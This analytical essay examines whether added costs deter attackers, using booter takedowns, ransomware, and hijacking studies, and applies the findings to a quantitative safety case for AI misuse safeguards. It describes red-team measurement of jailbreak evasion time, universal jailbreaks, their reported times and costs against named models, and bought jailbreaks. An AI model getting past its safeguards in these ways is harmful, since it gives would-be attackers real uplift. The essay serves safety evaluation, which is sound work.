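Collier and colleagues found the drops first and then matched them to events, which makes it easier to credit the police with a fall that had some other cause. The two court cases are the least convincing, because other sentences in the same period had no visible effect. The seizures are more persuasive, partly because their effects differed between countries in ways one might expect. After the Webstresser seizure, attacks fell in the United States and much of Europe but did not fall significantly in Russia. Attacks on the Netherlands more than doubled for four weeks, presumably in revenge against the Dutch police who had led the operation.

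Attacks often fall around Christmas anyway, which complicates the 2022 figures. In two of Vu and colleagues' four data sets, attacks also fell significantly at Christmas 2021, when there was no operation on this scale. Vu and colleagues try to allow for this in their models. For instance, a coefficient of −0.499 for the first wave means that attacks fell to e^(−0.499), or about 61 percent, of the number expected. Across the four data sets, the coefficients imply falls of 13 to 43 percent in the kinds of attack that booters typically sell. Vu and colleagues treat the measured drop as an upper bound on the seizures' effect.

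More than half of the booter sites seized in the first wave came back, after a median of one day, but with 80 to 90 percent fewer visitors. Yet after about six weeks the number of attacks had returned to its old level, and in some data sets it went higher. The two biggest booters had survived, and a few small new ones had opened. The seized sites' customers, or people like them, had evidently gone elsewhere. Because of this displacement, a researcher who looked only at the seized sites would have wrongly concluded that the operation had nearly wiped out the trade.

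The second wave had even less effect. All of the booters that lost a site returned, with a median time of two days. Visits to sites that had reappeared after the first wave fell by 70 percent but recovered within two weeks. Vu and colleagues take this as a sign that a smaller and more committed group of users remained.

We can see how that would happen with made-up numbers. Of 100 users, 80 are casual and have a 90 percent chance of quitting whenever the police act, while 20 are committed and have a 5 percent chance. The first operation removes 73 users. Of the 27 who remain, 19 are committed, so an identical second operation removes only about 8, or 30 percent. A third removes less than 10 percent. The average effect falls because the users who were easiest to deter have already left, even though no individual's chance of quitting has changed. The real second wave was also much smaller than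 the first, so the early loss of these users may explain only part of its failure.

In another case, a small obstacle did put off a lot of customers. When PayPal closed accounts that belonged to booters, the sites switched to Bitcoin. Collier and colleagues cite an analysis by Brunt and colleagues of the database of one booter, vDOS, which found that only 11 percent of the customers who had paid through PayPal went on to pay in Bitcoin. Bitcoin isn't very hard to use, so this looks like a strong reaction to a small obstacle. Some of the other 89 percent may have gone to another booter, though, and vDOS probably still made a profit.

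In the other case, the UK's National Crime Agency ran Google advertisements from December 2017 to June 2018 warning people in the UK who searched for a booter that denial-of-service attacks are illegal. The campaign cost a few thousand pounds. Attacks on the UK had been rising for a year but stopped rising during the campaign, while attacks on the United States increased slightly faster than before. Attacks on the UK began to rise again shortly after the advertisements ended. Later campaigns in other European countries had mixed results.

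The advertisements changed what people believed about the risk, without making an attack more expensive or difficult. Many booter customers had wrongly thought they were doing nothing illegal. *Taking Down Booters*, a summary by Vu and colleagues on Light Blue Touchpaper, describes the typical customer as young and inexperienced. Hardly any visitors to the seized sites had tried to hide who they were, and none had used Tor, the best-known tool for browsing anonymously. Customers like these can learn from a police warning that they are breaking the law, which a person planning a massacre would already know.

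### What happened when fewer victims paid

Victims can make a crime less profitable by refusing to pay, which affects a profit-seeking criminal much as an extra cost would. The security company SOCRadar, citing Verizon's 2026 report, says that 69 percent of ransomware victims did not pay, up from 65 percent a year earlier. The median payment fell from $150,000 to $139,875.

Multiplying the share of victims who paid by the median payment gives a crude idea of what an attack was worth:

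2025 edition: 0.35 × $150,000 = $52,500

2026 edition: 0.31 × $139,875 ≈ $43,400

This is a fall of about 17 percent. A proper calculation would use the average payment, which a few very large ransoms can push far above the median, so the true change could be quite different.

There is no sign that the gangs attacked less. Ransomware appeared in 48 percent of the breaches Verizon examined, up from 44 percent. The number of ransomware cases in its files must also have risen, because Verizon had never examined so many breaches in one edition, so the larger share doesn't just reflect a decline in other crimes. Verizon collects those files from other organisations, and better reporting may account for some of the rise. The figures also leave out attacks that failed.

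We would expect this from Herley's condition for profit if the gangs had a comfortable margin. Suppose an attack costs $10,000 to carry out. The gang's expected profit falls from $42,500 to $33,400, so attacking is still worthwhile. Only a gang that was already close to breaking even would give up. Some gangs may even attack more often to make up for the lost income. We can't tell from one year of figures which of these happened, but the figures are evidence against the idea that any noticeable loss of profit will reduce the number of criminals.

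### Who gives up?

The claim that modest costs deter most attackers fits the casual customers of booters best. They were only mildly interested in the crime, and many stopped when they had to pay in Bitcoin or learned from an advertisement that it was illegal. The sellers were harder to discourage. Of the 48 booters seized in the first wave, 23 never came back, but others took their place.

The claim overstates what the Google study found. Bots made most of the attempts, and one person can run a bot that makes thousands, so a high rate of blocked attempts is weak evidence of how many people gave up. The attackers had also already decided to attack, and Google stopped them partway. The study is mainly evidence of prevention, and an AI developer could reasonably take some encouragement from that. But the text-message code worked noticeably less well against attackers who had chosen a particular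 victim.

Some of these costs were also larger than "modest" suggests. Police in several countries worked together to seize the booters' sites, yet the fall in attacks lasted only about six weeks. The longest global effect in the table lasted 13 weeks. A gamer who wants revenge tonight may lose interest in that time, but someone with a two-year plan can wait three months for a new supplier.

All of these studies depend on counting many attackers. In one of Vu and colleagues' data sets, the first wave coincided with a fall from about 45,000 attacks a week to about 25,000. If 50 of those weekly attacks came from people whom no police operation would discourage, the graph would look the same and the estimated average effect would hardly change. This doesn't matter much for booters, because an attack by one of those people does about as much damage as any other.

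## How does attacker cost enter a safety argument for an AI system?

Researchers could count denial-of-service attacks before and after the police seized a booter. An AI developer can't do the same with attempts at mass murder, because the count would be close to zero with or without safeguards. Clymer and colleagues therefore estimate the risk from its components. In their hypothetical case, a hired team measures how long it takes to evade the safeguards, and experts estimate how long a would-be attacker would keep trying. The developer combines the two into an expected amount of harm per year.

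The top claim of this safety case is that the AI assistant doesn't increase expected harm by more than a threshold set by the developer. Clymer and colleagues suggest measuring harm in annual deaths or financial damage, but leave the choice of unit open. They also assume that the assistant would be dangerous without safeguards. If it weren't, the developer could show that it can't give serious help, and wouldn't need an argument about cost.

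### Measuring how long evasion takes

Specialists in the threat first write a set of harmful requests that represents what an attacker would need to ask. Hired testers, known as a red team, then try to get the assistant to fulfil them. A grader scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as an answer without safeguards). Each tester's results form a curve that relates time spent evading the safeguards to the number of requests fulfilled.

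Real account bans would constantly interrupt the testers and make the results erratic, so the developer instead tells them when they would have been banned and adds time to their score. A second team works out how much time to add by trying to get new accounts despite the identity checks. Suppose a tester takes 20 hours to get ten answers and would have been banned four times, and each new account takes 15 hours to get. The evasion cost is 20 + 4 × 15 = 80 hours, 60 of which come from the bans.

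The measured time should be shorter than a real attacker would need, so that any error makes the assistant look more dangerous than it is. Clymer and colleagues therefore want testers who are better at evasion than the attackers, have at least as many resources, and earn more when they succeed. The testers shouldn't own shares in the company, since they would then profit if the assistant looked safe. They may also start with the easiest requests, even though an attacker has to ask for what his project needs next.

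Testing continues after release, when many more people look for weaknesses. An attacker with no talent for evading safeguards can read about what they find or buy it from them.

### From time to expected harm

The calculation, which Clymer and colleagues call an uplift model, needs four quantities to estimate the risk in any situation:

- a is the expected number of attempts per year. An attempt counts only if someone spends more than two weeks on it.
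- D is the expected damage from each successful attempt.
- f(t) describes how willingness to pay varies among attackers. It is the probability density of T, the time that an attacker will invest before he stops.
- p(t) is the chance of success for someone who invests time t.

The expected harm per year is

R = aD ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

with the integral running from zero to infinity. The integral is the average chance of success across everyone who tries. For example, if half of the attackers stop after 30 days, when they have no chance, and half continue for 200 days, when they have a 4 percent chance, the average is 2 percent. Ten attempts a year and 1,000 deaths per success would then give an expected 200 deaths a year.

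The chance of success depends on what help is available, so there are three versions of the curve. We write p_none for a world without this assistant, p_pre for one where the assistant has no safeguards, and p_post for one where it has them. The uplift is the difference the safeguarded assistant makes:

U = R(post) − R(none)

The published formula for R(none) mistakenly contains p_pre where the definitions require p_none. As written, it would compare the safeguarded assistant with the unprotected one, and U would be negative for any safeguard that worked.

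Nobody can measure p_post directly, so Clymer and colleagues derive it from p_pre by adding the time spent on evasion:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Here r is the number of requests an attacker has had answered, and Q is the number he would make per day with an unprotected assistant, so he would need r/Q days to get r answers from it. E(r) is the total time he spends evading safeguards to get r answers. An attacker who makes two requests a day would get his 60th answer from an unprotected assistant on day 30. If he also spends 50 days evading safeguards, he gets it on day 80, with the same chance of success he would have had on day 30.

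The model represents safeguards only as this delay, and its length depends heavily on whether an attacker has to repeat the work. If evading the safeguards takes a day for each request, 60 requests take 60 days. But if he takes five days to find a universal jailbreak, an attack that works across a range of harmful requests, the delay is five days however many requests he makes. To prevent this, the hypothetical developer retrains its filters and its assistant every 24 hours on attacks it has discovered, so that a successful attack soon stops working.

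### How long will he keep trying?

We can see how much depends on persistence by choosing a simple form for f(t). Suppose that the time attackers persist follows an exponential distribution with mean τ, so that the share still at work after t days is exp(−t/τ). Suppose also that nobody can succeed before day m, and that anyone who gets that far has a fixed chance s. The risk from the unprotected assistant is

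R(pre) = aDs · exp(−m/τ)

A safeguard that adds E days moves the first possible success to day m + E, which gives

R(post) = aDs · exp(−(m + E)/τ) = R(pre) · exp(−E/τ)

The safeguard therefore multiplies the risk by exp(−E/τ), whatever the values of a, D, s and m. This also holds if the chance of success varies, as long as the whole delay comes before the first possible success.

A safeguard that delays attackers by 50 days cuts the risk by 63 percent if they persist for 50 days on average (exp(−1) ≈ 0.37), but by only about 10 percent if they persist for 500 days on average (exp(−0.1) ≈ 0.90). The red team measures the same delay in both cases. To cut the risk by 90 percent, the developer would need a delay of about 2.3 times the average time attackers persist, which is 115 days for the first group and more than three years for the second.

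The safety case concerns uplift, so we also need to know the risk without the assistant. As an invented example, suppose there are ten attempts a year, anyone who persists long enough to finish the work has a 10 percent chance of success, and each success kills 1,000 people. The work takes 200 days without the assistant, 100 days with an unprotected one and 150 days with a safeguarded one.

| Expected deaths per year | τ = 50 days | τ = 500 days |
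|---|---|---|
| Without the assistant | 18.3 | 670.3 |
| With the unprotected assistant | 135.3 | 818.7 |
| With the safeguarded assistant | 49.8 | 740.8 |
| Uplift from the unprotected assistant | 117.0 | 148.4 |
| Uplift from the safeguarded assistant | 31.5 | 70.5 |

If the threshold is 50 deaths a year, the assistant passes when τ is 50 days and fails when it is 500 days. The developer could evaluate its safeguards flawlessly and still make the wrong decision because the experts misjudged how persistent attackers are.

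The table also shows that the safeguards cut the uplift for patient attackers by about half, even though they cut the total risk from them by only about 10 percent. Patient attackers would often have succeeded without the assistant, so it mostly just saves them 100 days, and the safeguards reduce that saving by 50 days. If novices could never succeed without the assistant, however, R(none) would be zero, and the uplift would fall by the same 63 or 10 percent as the risk.

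If evasion took more than 100 days in this example, an attacker would finish sooner by ignoring the assistant, and the uplift would be zero however patient he was. Clymer and colleagues mention this as an easy case, which experts might be able to judge without a quantitative model. It is the best cost argument a developer could have, because it doesn't require knowing τ. But it works only if the assistant does nothing except save time. An attacker who could never learn the necessary skills from textbooks can't finish without the assistant, so it could still give him uplift even if evasion took more than 100 days.

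The average evasion time can also be misleading, which is one reason E(r) is a random variable in the model. Suppose half of the attackers find a working method online immediately and the other half need 100 days. The average is 50 days, but with τ at 50 days, the safeguard multiplies the risk by the average of 1 and exp(−2), which is about 0.57. The risk falls by 43 percent, but a developer who used the average delay would claim a 63 percent reduction.

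A developer could try to check the experts' f(t) against the persistence of cybercriminals, such as the hackers who were hired for a few hundred dollars and kept returning to the same mailbox. But if the developer took τ from people like them, and the attackers it feared were more patient, the calculation would overestimate how much the safeguards reduce risk.

### Who is left out?

Everything so far concerns the inexperienced individuals with less than $30,000 whom Clymer and colleagues call novices. A novice can still be extremely determined. Such a novice would have a very large T in the calculation, and the model could represent him properly if the experts knew how many such people there are.

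The safety case uses a claim labelled C1 to exclude determined people with more skill or money than a novice, such as a trained scientist with $10,000 or a group of amateurs with $100,000. In the summary of the case, C1 is that the assistant cannot pose the relevant kind of risk except by helping novices along one particular route to harm. In the full version, C1 is that the assistant can push risk above the threshold only through that route. This version doesn't mention novices, but the definition of an attempt is still limited to them.

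The difference matters because the second wording could be true while the model still underestimated the risk. For example, novices and trained groups might both use the only dangerous route, but the number of attempts, a, would include only the novices' attempts.

The only evidence the case lists for C1 is an expert assessment of tests of the assistant's dangerous capabilities. This can be reasonable for a system that mainly explains things, since specialists may learn little from it. But C1 then depends on a judgement about how much the assistant helps specialists, and the amount of help can change with every new model. If the judgement is wrong, measuring evasion cost can't fix the argument.

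Recent results make C1 harder to defend for cyberattacks. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a trial on a simulated company network that had no deliberately planted way in. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), both OpenAI models took control of the target systems in every completed run, without human direction. They did their own security research and built or repaired the tools they needed. A system that can do this might well save a skilled team work, though AISI didn't measure how much it would help a human attacker. The network also had no staff responding to the intrusion, and a misconfigured router gave the models an easier start than AISI intended.

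AISI ran these trials with the models' safeguards disabled, so the results are evidence about p_pre but not about evasion. The median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra. In the worked example, this corresponds to a lower m. If a better model makes the work 30 days shorter, the safeguards must add 30 more days of delay to keep the risk the same.

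Stronger actors also matter to the claim that the safeguards will stay in place, which Clymer and colleagues need for their argument. They support it partly by stating that no outsider seems likely to be both motivated and able to remove the safeguards. A state that stole a copy of the model could run it without the developer's filters or account bans, so the claim relies on an assumption about spies as well as about the developer's own conduct.

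### What the model simplifies

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the uplift model and admit that some are false, but they say a developer can make all of them conservative, meaning that errors will overstate the risk. One assumption is that the number of attempts is fixed. This is conservative in ignoring deterrence, but it also ignores people whom the assistant encourages to start, which can understate the risk. If the assistant raised the number of attempts in the worked example from 10 to 15 a year, the uplift with τ at 50 would be 56.4 deaths instead of 31.5, and the assistant would fail the test it had passed.

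Another assumption is that the assistant affects risk only by changing how much time an attempt takes. Other deterrents count only if someone converts them into time, as the hypothetical developer does with account bans. The developer also reports the worst users to the police. The prospect of prison might frighten a novice more than a month of extra work would, but the equations have no term for it.

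The equations also leave out money, even though the definition of a novice depends on it. Someone who can pay $5,000 for a working jailbreak avoids nearly all of the delay. The safety case deals with this outside the equations, by giving the red team a cash budget and letting it buy attacks on black markets, as a novice could. The developer also buys up attacks when their price falls to what a novice might conceivably pay.

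Clymer and colleagues also account for a sudden failure of the safeguards by simulating a universal jailbreak that appears after release and makes the assistant as helpful as an unprotected one. In their example, annual risk takes three months to climb past the threshold, because attackers still need time to finish their projects. The developer promises to respond within one month, so it has time to repair the safeguards or restrict access.

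This margin depends on the assumption that an attacker makes a fixed number of requests per day and gains little from making more. A patient attacker might instead ask all his questions during the month when the safeguards are down and spend the next year acting on the answers. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge a related limit, which is that their kind of safety case is hard to justify for threats where a small number of requests is enough to cause serious harm.

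They call the uplift model a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters" and advise caution when a conclusion is sensitive to its details. They argue that an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none, and that developers can respond to uncertainty with conservative choices. But they warn that very conservative evaluations could raise false alarms and burden companies for no benefit.

The first part of this defence is fair, because a developer who writes down the formula has to state a value for persistence that critics can challenge, and one who says only that safeguards "make misuse harder" does not. The second part works well for evasion time, because a developer can hire better testers and pay them more. It works less well for persistence, because there is no obvious point at which an estimate becomes safe. With a 50-day delay, raising persistence (τ) from 50 to 500 days removes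 most of the credit for the safeguards, and a few people have spent much longer than 500 days on a cause.

### How evasion cost has changed

Evasion time is the part of the argument that testers can measure, and it has risen a lot for some models. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the first system and more than seven hours in the second, roughly 40 times as long. AISI has nevertheless found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested.

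This increase comes from comparing two tests, although a government statement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, makes it sound like a general trend by describing it as an increase "between model generations". In the first test, the expert could use a weakness that was already public, while in the second he had to develop a new attack. Biological misuse is also one of the best-defended areas. AISI found that the same model could be much easier to break for other harmful requests, and that basic, widely available attacks still worked on some recent systems. In a talk called *State of Jailbreaks*, the head of AISI's red team said that the latest models from some companies took about 30 minutes to break and those from others about five hours.

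Seven hours is about one working day. If that were the whole delay and τ were 50 working days, the safeguards would multiply the risk by exp(−1/50), a reduction of 2 percent. This is far too pessimistic for novices, because the seven hours don't include time lost to account bans, and AISI expects novices to need much longer than its experts, though it doesn't give a figure. But a novice would have to take 50 times as long as the expert to reach the 50-day delay in the worked example.

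The experts had other advantages too. When AISI tested OpenAI's biological safeguards, OpenAI gave it unreleased prototypes, internal policy guidance and access to the reasoning of the company's monitoring models. OpenAI also switched off some protections so that AISI could study others separately. An equally talented outsider would probably need more time, but may not have to find a way past the safeguards if someone else has published one.

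Newer tests don't show another rise on the same scale. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that in 2026, AISI's team took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every harmful cyber request OpenAI supplied. This figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier seven hours, because that test covered biology rather than cyberattacks. OpenAI updated its safeguards after the GPT-5.5 test, but AISI couldn't verify how well the final version worked. The security company Penligent says that OpenAI's documentation for the next model, GPT-5.6, reports universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of AISI's testing before launch, some developed within hours.

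For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* gives a refusal rate instead of a time. The model refused 91.5 percent of requests in the company's own cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every try had the same independent chance of getting through, an attacker would need about 12 tries on average instead of 2.4. But attackers learn from their failures, and a try may take a minute or a day, so we can't convert the refusal rate into a value of E. Jailbreak resistance can also get worse during development. OpenAI saw this happen during its work on GPT-6.2 and adjusted what the models would refuse, according to the company document that thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

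Hours of human work may also become a poor measure of evasion cost. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. An attacker who can run such a program pays mostly for computing and can do other things while it runs.

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, already measures evasion cost in money. It ran the same automated attacks against four models and estimated what an attacker with its tools would have to spend to find a jailbreak that worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in an area. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) puts the cost at $58 for Grok 4.5 across all the areas tested, and at less than $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no such jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

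A novice with nearly $30,000 could easily afford the first two and might afford the others. The $14,000 is a lower bound for one set of attacks, and people with other methods may pay less. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* mentions a universal jailbreak that did get GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. FAR.AI also warns that its figures assume a low-effort attacker and aren't market prices.

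R(none) includes the risk from competitors' assistants, so the model that is cheapest to break affects every other developer's calculation. If a novice can get equally good help from a competitor's assistant for $58, R(none) is already high, and another assistant adds little to it even with weak safeguards. Its U would be small even though R(post) would be large.

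## Do added costs deter people who are not after money?

Some airline hijackers demanded a ransom, some wanted to get to Cuba, and some wanted publicity for a political cause. In the early 1970s they all began to face the same airport security, which gives researchers a rare chance to compare how people with different motives respond to the same obstacles.

Dugan and colleagues made this comparison using 826 hijacking attempts from 1947 to 1985. They classed 123 of them as terrorism because the hijackers used or threatened violence for a political, economic, religious or social goal. The other 700 or so included ransom demands, flights to Cuba, bids for asylum and attempts by mentally unstable people.

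Hijacking attempts peaked in 1969 for flights from US airports, at 39, and in 1970 for flights from other countries, at 64. Cuba made hijacking a crime in October 1970, and US regulators ordered tighter passenger screening in January 1972. Within about a month in early 1973, US airports installed metal detectors, the United States and Cuba promised to prosecute hijackers or send them back, and police began to guard every US passenger checkpoint. These three measures came so close together that Dugan and colleagues could measure only their combined effect.

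The 1973 measures against hijacking combined obstacles with the threat of punishment. Metal detectors lowered a hijacker's chance of getting a gun on board, while the agreement with Cuba meant that a hijacker who reached Havana could still be imprisoned. A fall in hijackings alone wouldn't show which of these had deterred people.

### How much did each group respond?

Dugan and colleagues modelled the hazard of a new hijacking, which is the rate at which the next attempt arrives, given that it hasn't happened yet:

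h(Y) = λ₀(Y) · exp(β₁ · policies + β₂ · purpose + β₃ · context)

Y is the number of days until the next attempt and λ₀ is a baseline rate. The context includes the year and how many recent hijackings had succeeded. As in the booter studies, raising e to the power of a policy's coefficient gives the size of its effect, here called the hazard ratio. A ratio of 0.5 means that attempts arrived at half the previous rate.

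| Effect of the 1973 measures | Non-terrorist hijackings | Terrorist hijackings |
|---|---|---|
| Number of hijackings | 700 | 123 |
| Coefficient (standard error) | −0.996 (0.184) | −0.644 (0.410) |
| Hazard ratio | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| 95 percent interval for the ratio | 0.26 to 0.53 | 0.24 to 1.17 |

The rate fell by an estimated 63 percent for ordinary hijackers and 47 percent for terrorists. The figure for terrorists is much less certain, and could be anything from a fall of 76 percent to a rise of 17 percent. That range includes no effect, but it also includes the whole range for ordinary hijackers.

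According to the paper's abstract, the policies significantly reduced non-terrorist hijackings but not terrorist ones, which is correct in the statistical sense of "significantly". In the discussion, this becomes a claim that the policies "had no impact" on terrorist attempts, which the data don't support. A significance test measures how surprising a result would be if the policy had done nothing. If the result would not be surprising, the policy may have done nothing, or the data may be too limited to show an effect.

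The data included only 123 terrorist hijackings. Dugan and colleagues measured a coefficient of −0.644 for terrorists, a 47 percent fall, but it had to reach about −0.674 to count as significant by their standard. With 700 terrorist hijackings, the standard error would have been around 0.17, and the same fall would easily have been significant. Even if the measures had deterred terrorists exactly as much as other hijackers, a sample this small would have missed the effect about one time in five.

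To find out whether the two groups responded differently, we have to compare them directly:

z = (0.996 − 0.644) / √(0.184² + 0.410²) ≈ 0.78

If terrorists and other hijackers responded identically, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 43 percent of the time. Dugan and colleagues report the same z and call it "only weak support" for their hypothesis that security affects terrorists less. But the data fit an equal response and a much weaker response by terrorists about equally well, so we can't conclude that terrorists were as easy to deter as other hijackers.

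### Where the hijackers boarded

A simpler explanation for the gap may be where the flights departed. US airports installed metal detectors first, and other countries followed at different times. After the 1973 measures, hijacking attempts fell by 80 percent on flights from US airports and by 48 percent on flights from elsewhere. Only five terrorist hijackings began in the United States, so the 47 percent fall in terrorist hijackings comes almost entirely from flights that departed from other countries, and it is nearly identical to the 48 percent fall for all such flights.

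A rough calculation shows that geography could account for most of the gap between the terrorist and non-terrorist coefficients, without any difference in motive. About 37 percent of the non-terrorist hijackings began in the United States, compared with 4 percent of the terrorist ones. Averaging the US coefficient (−1.598) and the foreign one (−0.653) in those proportions gives −1.00 for non-terrorists and −0.69 for terrorists, close to the measured values of −0.996 and −0.644. This isn't a proper analysis, because coefficients from separate models don't combine this neatly. The model's variable for US flights allows the United States to have more or fewer hijackings overall, but it doesn't allow the 1973 measures to work better there.

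The results for the earlier policies are another reason for caution. After the 1972 screening order, the estimated hazard of terrorist hijackings fell by 64 percent, while that of other hijackings hardly changed. The order probably didn't cause this fall, because it applied only to flights from US airports, where terrorists almost never struck. The fall also wasn't statistically significant. The 47 percent fall after 1973 comes from the same small and erratic sample, so it doesn't prove that terrorists respond to security.

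Non-terrorist hijackings may have fallen partly because there were fewer successful ones to copy. Holden's 1986 study, which Dugan and colleagues summarise, estimated that each successful hijacking for ransom in the United States inspired two more attempts on average, usually within about six weeks. If that is right, a metal detector that stopped one hijacker also prevented attempts by people who would have copied him. Dugan and colleagues found that a run of successes was followed by more non-terrorist hijackings, but they found no such pattern for terrorists. They adjusted for successes among the three most recent attempts, which may not capture all of the copying.

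Hijackers are also hard to sort by motive. In November 1972, three members of the Black Panther Party hijacked a Southern Airways jet, made political demands, asked for $2 million and had the plane flown to Havana. Dugan and colleagues put this case in all three of their categories. *A Situational Model for Distinguishing Terrorist and Non-Terrorist Aerial Hijackings, 1948–2007* (Fahey, LaFree and colleagues, 2011) used an updated version of the data covering 22 more years, yet counted only 122 terrorist hijackings, one fewer than the earlier study. Fahey and colleagues must have dropped or reclassified some of the older cases, and with so few terrorist hijackings, a few changes could noticeably alter the result.

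### Did terrorists switch to other attacks?

A group that can no longer hijack aircraft may switch to other kinds of attack. In *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, Enders and Sandler (1993) studied attacks by transnational terrorists from 1968 to 1988, using a model in which the number of attacks of one kind could depend on earlier attacks of other kinds. They found that metal detectors reduced hijackings but increased kidnappings, assassinations and sieges in which attackers barricaded themselves in with hostages. When governments fortified embassies, there were fewer of these sieges and, in the long run, more assassinations.

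These findings give little reason to hope that metal detectors reduce terrorism as a whole, but they also contradict the idea that terrorists ignore added obstacles. A group that gives up hijacking for kidnapping because it can't get guns through an airport has responded to an obstacle, even if it is as committed to its cause as before.

Threats of retaliation seem to have had less effect. Enders and Sandler found that the Reagan administration's "get tough" policy, which included two laws in 1984 and a raid on Libya in 1986, had no noticeable long-term effect on attacks against US interests. The rational-choice condition predicts this for attackers who expect to die or don't mind prison. However, the data end two years after the raid, which is a short time for detecting a long-term effect.

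For their review, *The Effectiveness of Counter‐Terrorism Strategies*, Lum, Kennedy and Sherley (2006) found more than 20,000 studies of terrorism, but only seven evaluated a counter-terrorism programme with even moderate rigour. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates crime-prevention measures, summarises their results on airport security, which came from five studies. Tighter security was associated with about 6.25 fewer hijackings per unit of time and about 6.8 more attacks of other kinds. The reviewers found no significant change in attacks overall.

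These findings don't establish that one assassination or kidnapping replaced every hijacking prevented. A net change that isn't statistically significant could still be a real fall or rise, just as it could for terrorist hijackings after 1973. The five studies also aren't independent tests, because four of them used data from between 1968 and 1988. And other kinds of terrorism may have grown in the 1970s for reasons unrelated to airports, in which case some of the 6.8 extra attacks would have happened anyway.

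One way to separate these explanations is to follow the groups that used to attack aircraft, since they would have had to switch. Hsu and Apel (2015), in *A Situational Model of Displacement and Diffusion*, did this with records from the Global Terrorism Database. They argue that displacement is "far from inevitable". Some of the changes they found looked like displacement, while others looked like what criminologists call a diffusion of benefits, in which crimes that a measure wasn't aimed at also decline. This could happen if, for instance, a group overestimates how much security has improved and calls off attacks that a metal detector could not have stopped.

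Other studies have similar findings. *Unstoppable?* (Hsu, 2011) examined three security measures and found that they worked, in most cases without displacement. *A Time-Series Analysis of Terrorism* (Hsu, Vásquez and McDowall, 2018) tested whether tighter security inside the United States after September 2001 pushed terrorists towards American targets abroad, and found no support for this.

Whether people switch to another kind of attack probably depends on what they wanted from the original one. Someone who hijacked a plane to get to Cuba can't get there by kidnapping an ambassador, but a group that wanted publicity can get it from an embassy siege. We should therefore expect political attackers to switch more often than hijackers who just wanted transport. An attacker who wants to kill as many people as possible also has other methods, but most of them would kill far fewer people.

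### When is displacement still a gain?

Counts of attacks treat every attack as equal, which is a poor way to judge safeguards against catastrophe. Suppose ten people want to use an AI system to help them build a weapon that would kill 10,000 people, and each has a 1 percent chance of success. Each attempt then carries an expected 100 deaths. The alternative is a conventional attack that works half the time and kills ten people, or five expected deaths per attempt. (All these figures are invented.)

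| What the ten attackers do | Expected deaths |
|---|---|
| All try to build the weapon | 1,000 |
| All switch to one conventional attack each | 50 |
| All switch to 20 conventional attacks each | 1,000 |
| All get equally good help with the weapon elsewhere | 1,000 |

If a safeguard makes all ten switch to a single conventional attack each, the number of attempts stays the same and the expected number of successful attacks rises from 0.1 to 5, but expected deaths fall by 95 percent. A review that counted incidents, as the airport studies did, would record this safeguard as a failure.

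Even a review that counted deaths would probably misjudge the safeguard. Without it, there is a 90 percent chance that all ten weapon projects would fail and kill nobody. An observer who compared those ten failures with five successful conventional attacks would see deaths rise from none to about 50. The safeguard helps by preventing a disaster that probably wouldn't have happened, so the benefit would seldom show up in the records.

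In general, a switch from method A to method B reduces expected harm if

k × p_B × D_B < p_A × D_A

where p is the chance of success, D is the number of deaths from a success, and k is the number of attacks with B that an attacker makes in place of one with A. The table shows that the gain disappears if k reaches 20. This could happen if conventional attacks are so much quicker that someone who would have spent years on one weapon carries out a whole campaign instead.

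The gain also disappears if the attackers would almost certainly have failed with the weapon. If each attacker had a 0.02 percent chance of success rather than 1 percent, ten attempts would cause 20 expected deaths. Diverting everyone to conventional attacks would raise this to 50, because a hopeless weapon project would have kept them occupied. A developer who claims credit for diverting attackers therefore needs some evidence that the method it blocked had a real chance of working.

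The last row of the table is the most awkward for an AI company. The severity argument doesn't apply to an attacker who gets the same help from a competitor's assistant, because he hasn't given up the weapon.

In practice, security measures haven't always pushed terrorists towards less deadly methods. In the US National Science Foundation article *Game Theorist Describes Unintended Consequences of U.S. Counterterrorism Policies*, Sandler says that terrorists responded to security by shifting to less protected places and people. He and Enders found that the number of incidents fell after the Cold War while the likelihood of death or injury rose. They attribute this partly to a growing number of religious groups and amateurs among terrorists, not to displacement alone.

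Hijacking shows how hard it is to estimate D. Many hijackers in the 1960s and 1970s wanted a destination or a ransom, so an analyst in 1973 might reasonably have thought that a hijacking was less deadly than an assassination campaign. The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed thousands of people, which made the earlier prevention of hijackings look more valuable in hindsight. They also showed that screening could not reliably stop determined hijackers.

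### Hackers with a cause

Volunteer hacking is much easier than hijacking, so it gives us some idea of how long political enthusiasm lasts when acting on it is easy. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, commentators predicted that civilians would join a long cyberwar. In *Getting Bored of Cyberwar*, Vu, Thomas and colleagues (2022) tested this by tracking two simple kinds of attack, denial of service and defacement (replacing a web page with the hacker's own message), during the first half of that year.

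Defacements of Russian sites jumped from almost none to 209 on the day of the invasion, then returned to normal after about two weeks. Denial-of-service attacks began to rise about a week after the invasion and stayed high for around a month. The Ukrainian government had called for volunteers to join an "IT Army", which published targets and free attack tools on a Telegram channel. The channel had more than 300,000 participants at one point, but by May and June its instructions were getting about a quarter of the response they had received in March.

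Nobody had made these attacks more expensive; the tools were still free and booters were still cheap. Two hackers interviewed for the study said they had run out of targets or lost interest, and one of them described his part in the war as "I join fast and leave fast". One also became afraid of arrest after the attacks made the news. The study therefore doesn't show how volunteers respond to a higher price, but it suggests that many would drop out of any project that took more than a few weeks, with or without safeguards.

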